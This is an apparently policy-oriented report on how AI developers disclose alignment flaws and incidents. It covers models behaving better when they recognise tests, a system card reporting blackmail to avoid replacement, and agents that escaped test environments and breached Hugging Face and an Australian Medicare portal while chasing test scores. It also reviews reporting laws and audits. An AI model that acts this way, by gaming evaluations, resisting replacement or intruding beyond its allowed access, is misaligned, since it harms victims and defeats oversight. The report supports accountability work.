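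Developers have also found in their own safety tests that models sometimes recognise they are being tested and behave better as a result. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in one automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. The same month, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, reported that special training had cut o3's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model more often mentioned being tested, and the researchers found that this reasoning itself reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

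By February 2026, the problem had begun to affect whether an outside evaluator could reach a conclusion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that Apollo saw high levels of this awareness in preliminary tests and did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A clean test result can be misleading if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in 1% of tests. Someone who runs 100 tests then has a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with under 1% if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real tasks.

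This makes reports from both real use and testing easier to dismiss. If a user reports that an agent falsified a spreadsheet at work, the developer may rerun the task in a test environment, see honest behaviour and close the report. If a researcher reports misbehaviour from a test environment, the developer can reply that the model treated the task as a game. Records of real use would settle many of these disputes, but the developer usually holds most of those records.

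### System cards and the developer's own disclosures

When a company finds an alignment flaw in its own model, it is the finder, the vendor and the publisher. Outsiders don't know about the flaw, so they don't set a deadline for disclosing it. Companies mainly publish such findings in system cards, which accompany major releases and describe the developer's safety tests and their results.

A system card can disclose a lot about a model's flaws. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reported that the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it in 84% of runs of one scenario. The card also included Apollo's advice against releasing an early version because of how often it deceived and schemed. Anthropic says it addressed much of this in later versions. It published both findings before the public could have discovered them independently, and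 it could have tried to keep Apollo's criticism private.

The developer still chooses the tests, the publication date and the wording. If a system card does not mention a flaw, readers cannot tell whether the developer left out an unfavourable result or never thought to run the test. OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards only "for big new launches", so the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not get one. The company had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. OpenAI has since promised to explain known limitations when it announces smaller updates.

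A model that a company uses only internally may never get a card, yet a highly capable internal research model was the main driver of the most serious agent incident of 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests or training, although nobody had instructed them to attack those organisations. The cases also show how well or badly disclosure worked when the party that needed the warning was a victim rather than a vendor.

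#### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents entered systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses an OpenAI presentation to reconstruct how OpenAI found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke certain credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

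OpenAI announced its responsibility for the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the intrusion, and concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

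Hugging Face published its own technical account, and OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to assess the agents' behaviour. The two organisations published 91 pages on the same day in August that OpenAI released its 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

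In July, Fortune reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass a test. METR's later outside assessment concluded that they seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored, and that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. To prevent a repeat, a developer needs to know which explanation is right, because locking away the answers would not stop agents that were studying the scorer.

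But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. The earlier warning signs fell outside that period, so the main public account of why OpenAI staff did not act on them comes from OpenAI itself.

#### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The non-public material it accessed included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

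Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to show who knew what and when:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
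| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials have now heard |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI found the breach only because it had begun searching old records after the Hugging Face attack. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency's monitoring had missed it for nearly three months.

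The company then took at least 29 days to tell the victim. Kwon said staff had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also told the inquiry that they had seen it as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

OpenAI had in effect followed the etiquette of vulnerability disclosure. It wrote to an address for security tips from the public, described a "security vulnerability" and offered supporting evidence. This would have been good practice for a researcher who had noticed a weakness in the portal, but OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own agent. The agency treated the message as a tip to check. Services Australia's public page for such tips, *Report a cyber security system risk*, directs people to report cyber-attacks through a separate form run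 by the Australian Signals Directorate.

The agency also had reason to check the email before raising an alarm, since a public inbox receives many false reports. A phone call to the government's cyber security centre would have been taken more seriously than an email, and OpenAI could have made one on 12 August.

OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations immediately, even when it does not fully understand what happened. It alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents.

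#### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure came at least three months after the first breach. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Anthropic also searched its records for intrusions in Australia. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the inquiry that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found none involving government websites. This is useful evidence, but no outsider can check it without the transcripts. That matters because the victim's own systems had not revealed anything in the Medicare case.

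### Flaw reports and accident reports

A flaw report can stay under embargo while the vendor prepares a fix, but an accident report describes an event that has already happened. The people affected need to hear about it quickly so they can preserve their logs and look for damage, and a delay mostly protects the party at fault.

An early notice will contain mistakes, as OpenAI's did. The company updated its first statement on Hugging Face several times and added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends such changes as long as each correction is dated, because readers can then see what the company knew at each point. Kwon similarly said at the hearing that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

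Accident investigators also look beyond the component that failed. They would ask why positive user ratings outweighed the testers' doubts in the GPT-4o case, and why nobody acted on the earlier warnings in the Hugging Face case. A flaw report about the model would leave out both questions, although the answers might prevent several flaws from causing harm.

Aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. US airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and its investigators publish their findings. Pilots can report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. AI has no reporting system as well established, but several governments have begun to require incident reports from AI companies.

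#### What the laws require

| Rule | What developers must report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | The same, for companies that signed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people face imminent danger of death or serious injury |
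| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under the code of practice, signatories have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harms. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

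SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, and death or injury follows
- a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury follows
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

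Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the Office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The Office therefore gets some information about models that never receive a system card. New York's law follows California's closely but has a much shorter reporting deadline.

These thresholds are high. The Medicare intrusion killed nobody, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had exposed patient records, so it would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California. If it had counted, OpenAI's reporting deadline would have been 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it sent the email. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to the fourth category because the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived anyone and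 how much the event revealed about catastrophic risk. The flattering GPT-4o update would hardly fit any of the four categories.

Under the American laws and the EU Act, reports also go to public authorities, and the developer doesn't have to warn the organisation its agent broke into. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they decide whether to notify victims, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

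#### Australia's planned rules

In November 2026 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review into the Medicare case. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Albanese went further and said companies would have to report. He also promised a regulator that can fine companies and evaluate models independently, with legislation to follow in 2027.

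A duty to report misaligned behaviour would cover more than the American laws do, because it would not depend on death, injury or catastrophic risk. It would also be harder to define, because models depart from their instructions in small ways all the time. A regulator that received a report of every forbidden shortcut an agent took would learn little from most of the reports. A workable rule might require a report of any unauthorised access to someone else's system, however minor the damage, and leave lesser departures to periodic summaries.

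Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This resembles the treatment of pilots and gives companies a reason to report breaches that nobody else has noticed. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by a model. If that offence applied to companies that reported their own breaches, it would discourage reporting.

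The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. The emails that revealed the delays in Canberra became public only after a senator asked for them. Other agencies could learn more from an investigation that disclosed the victim's mistakes as well as the developer's.

### Outsiders' reports, audits and staff

Outsiders noticed two of the clearest cases before the developer had fully understood them. ChatGPT users complained about the flattery within days, and Hugging Face detected an intrusion that OpenAI had not yet connected to its own agents. That discovery led OpenAI to search its old records, where it found the Medicare breach. Outsiders can also test any released model, and they have less reason than the developer to overlook what they find.

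This is an argument for giving people a place to send such reports. A user who notices that a chatbot's personality has changed has no proof of concept, but a developer that counted these complaints by model version could detect a shift that its tests had missed. California's law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to let the public report critical safety incidents.

Outsiders are much less useful when the behaviour occurs in internal tests or leaves no visible trace. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was searching around 50 petabytes of data for misaligned behaviour, using about 7,000 dedicated processors and spending more than $500,000 a day. No volunteer could run such a search, even with permission. An affected organisation can only examine its own logs, and in the Medicare case the agency had not noticed anything in them.

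Auditors with access to the developer's records fit these cases better. METR and Redwood showed what such auditors can contribute, and how much depends on who sets the terms. An auditor allowed to examine only seven days of records cannot discover that the problem started in May. A regulator could fix this by choosing the auditor and letting it follow the evidence back in time, as accident investigators do.

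Employees can also learn of flaws early. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o before release, and if the company ignored a more dangerous warning, an employee might need to report it externally. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection does not cover every engineer who might come across a worrying log. In the EU, general whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

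Whistleblowing works badly for ambiguous evidence, however. A tester who only felt that a model was slightly off would have had nothing illegal to report and might have been wrong. Managers should weigh such doubts when deciding whether to release a model, and give a written reason if they overrule them, so that an investigator can later see what the company knew.

An organisation that finds unexplained activity by an AI agent may not know which developer to ask. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems, and OpenAI did not recognise the agents as its own until 20 July. A shared contact point could send the times and technical traces of an intrusion to every large developer and ask each to search its records. This would help a victim more than a form for describing a flaw in a model it cannot name.
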